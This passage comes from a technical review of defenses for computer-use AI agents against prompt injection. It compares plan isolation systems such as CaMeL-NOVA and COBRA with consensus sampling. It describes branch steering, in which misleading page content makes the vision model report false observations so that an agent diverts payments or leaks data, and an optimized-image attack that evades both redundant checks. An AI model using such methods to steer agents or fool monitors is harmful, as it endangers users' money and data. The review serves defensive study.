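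A fixed plan makes the system less flexible. The planner can't handle a request such as "do what this email asks", because the steps depend on text it must not read. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that most other defenses also can't support tasks whose steps depend on context.

### One-shot plans for agents that operate a screen

A fixed plan seems especially unsuitable for an agent that uses a mouse and keyboard. The same click can open a menu or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen, whereas a command to send an email means the same thing everywhere. Most of these agents look at the screen after every action before choosing the next, so injected text can influence every decision.

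In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write the whole program in advance, with branches for situations that might arise. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, runs each part of the program in three stages. A vision model first describes the screen. A separate call then compares the description with a prediction, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns a fixed verdict. Finally, the software follows the matching branch and clicks or types, using screen positions from the vision model.

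The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL plans on AgentDojo, a benchmark with text-based tools. Roughly half of the steps in a plan were fallbacks that did not run. This redundancy in the planning made a large difference. On 60 tasks, the system solved 58% within three attempts, while a version without the three-stage method and other guidance on navigation solved 18%.

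Foerster and colleagues measured the loss in task success on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks. They first ran three agents without isolation, for up to 15 steps each, then tried CaMeL-NOVA on the tasks each agent had solved.

| Agent | Tasks solved without isolation | Solved again with isolation, one attempt | Solved again, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
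| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

Foerster and colleagues report that isolation retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance if the system gets five attempts and something can recognize the successful one. With a single attempt, the figure is 28%. The comparison is also somewhat biased against the isolated system, because the original agents might not solve all the same tasks on a second run.

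With one attempt per task, the small UI-TARS agent did worse with isolation. Of the 339 tasks that a program could grade, it solved 60 without isolation and 51 with it. The isolated version solved 77 within three attempts, but its apparent gain comes from comparing that figure with the 60 solved in one attempt. The planner mattered more than the model reading the screen. On a subset of 17 tasks, GPT-5 plans solved 12, while the two weakest of nine planners solved 4 each.

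### What an attacker can still influence

An attacker can't add actions to a CaMeL-NOVA plan. In later tests on the OS-Harm benchmark, CaMeL-NOVA stopped all 51 attacks that tried to give the agent new instructions. But misleading content on a page can make the vision model report something false, and the agent may then follow a branch of the plan that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

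The damage an attacker can do depends on what the plan already contains. One false observation may be enough to send the agent to the wrong website or make the task fail. An attacker can divert a payment only if the plan already includes a payment, and doing so takes at least two false observations that fit together. An attacker can steal data only if the plan already reads information and sends it somewhere.

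Foerster and colleagues tried to catch false observations with redundant ones, an approach they compare to N-version programming. In the first check, an independent model compares the vision model's finding with the page's underlying structure. The second adds another independent model, which compares the finding with the screenshot. If either model suspects an attack, the program stops.

The first check flagged 6 of 10 runs of one attack and raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks. The second flagged 5 of 10 runs of a harder attack and raised false alarms on 3 of the 17. An attack that used an optimized image got past both, even at a setting that allowed many false alarms. The checks use different models and forms of input, but both examine a page that the attacker partly controls, so both can fail on the same attack.

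They were also expensive. The isolated agent used 1.9 times as many tokens as the original, and the second check raised this to 6.6 times. For the 17 tasks, with up to five attempts each, the bill for commercial models rose from $5.40 to $18.37.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this weakness. Attacks succeeded in 65 of 74 tests against CaMeL-NOVA, almost as many as the 67 against an ordinary agent. Before the agent sees the screen, the paper's new system, COBRA, limits which websites, operations and values each branch may use. Ordinary software then checks every outgoing request against those limits. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks and wrongly blocked 4 of 138 harmless runs.

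These limits come from the user's request and from approved descriptions of websites and tools, so a misleading page can't change them. They protect less well when that information is incomplete. In tests on another benchmark, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded when COBRA had only a list of the websites the plan allowed, and none succeeded when it also had a list of each site's operations. It still can't detect harmful text in an otherwise permitted comment.

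Agents are still less flexible within COBRA. On 361 tasks with up to five attempts each, Sonnet 5 solved 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% within COBRA. Kimi K2.5 solved 42.1% and 25.5%, respectively. Zingrillo and colleagues avoided some first-attempt failures by generating five plans and merging them into one with more fallback branches. With merged plans, 27 of 55 tasks that had needed several attempts succeeded on the first.

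### Assumptions and costs of the two designs

| | Consensus sampling | Plan isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Main threat | Malicious or faulty models | Instructions hidden in content |
| What it has to trust | At least s of the models, without knowing which | The planner, the user's request and the software that runs the plan |
| What else it needs | Access to output probabilities, and safe models that overlap | Steps that the planner can foresee |
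| What can still go wrong | Enough models share a fault or fall for the same prompt | False information changes a value or selects a harmful branch |
| Main cost | Unanswered requests | Tasks that need more flexibility than the plan allows |

A prompt injection that works on every model defeats consensus sampling, and a planner with a backdoor defeats isolation, so neither design replaces the other. In principle, a system could combine them by using consensus sampling to choose the plan. However, different CaMeL-NOVA plans for the same task had only about 4% of their possible execution paths in common, even though one planner wrote them all. Plans from several planners would probably overlap too little for the planners to agree on a complete program, so the system would rarely act.
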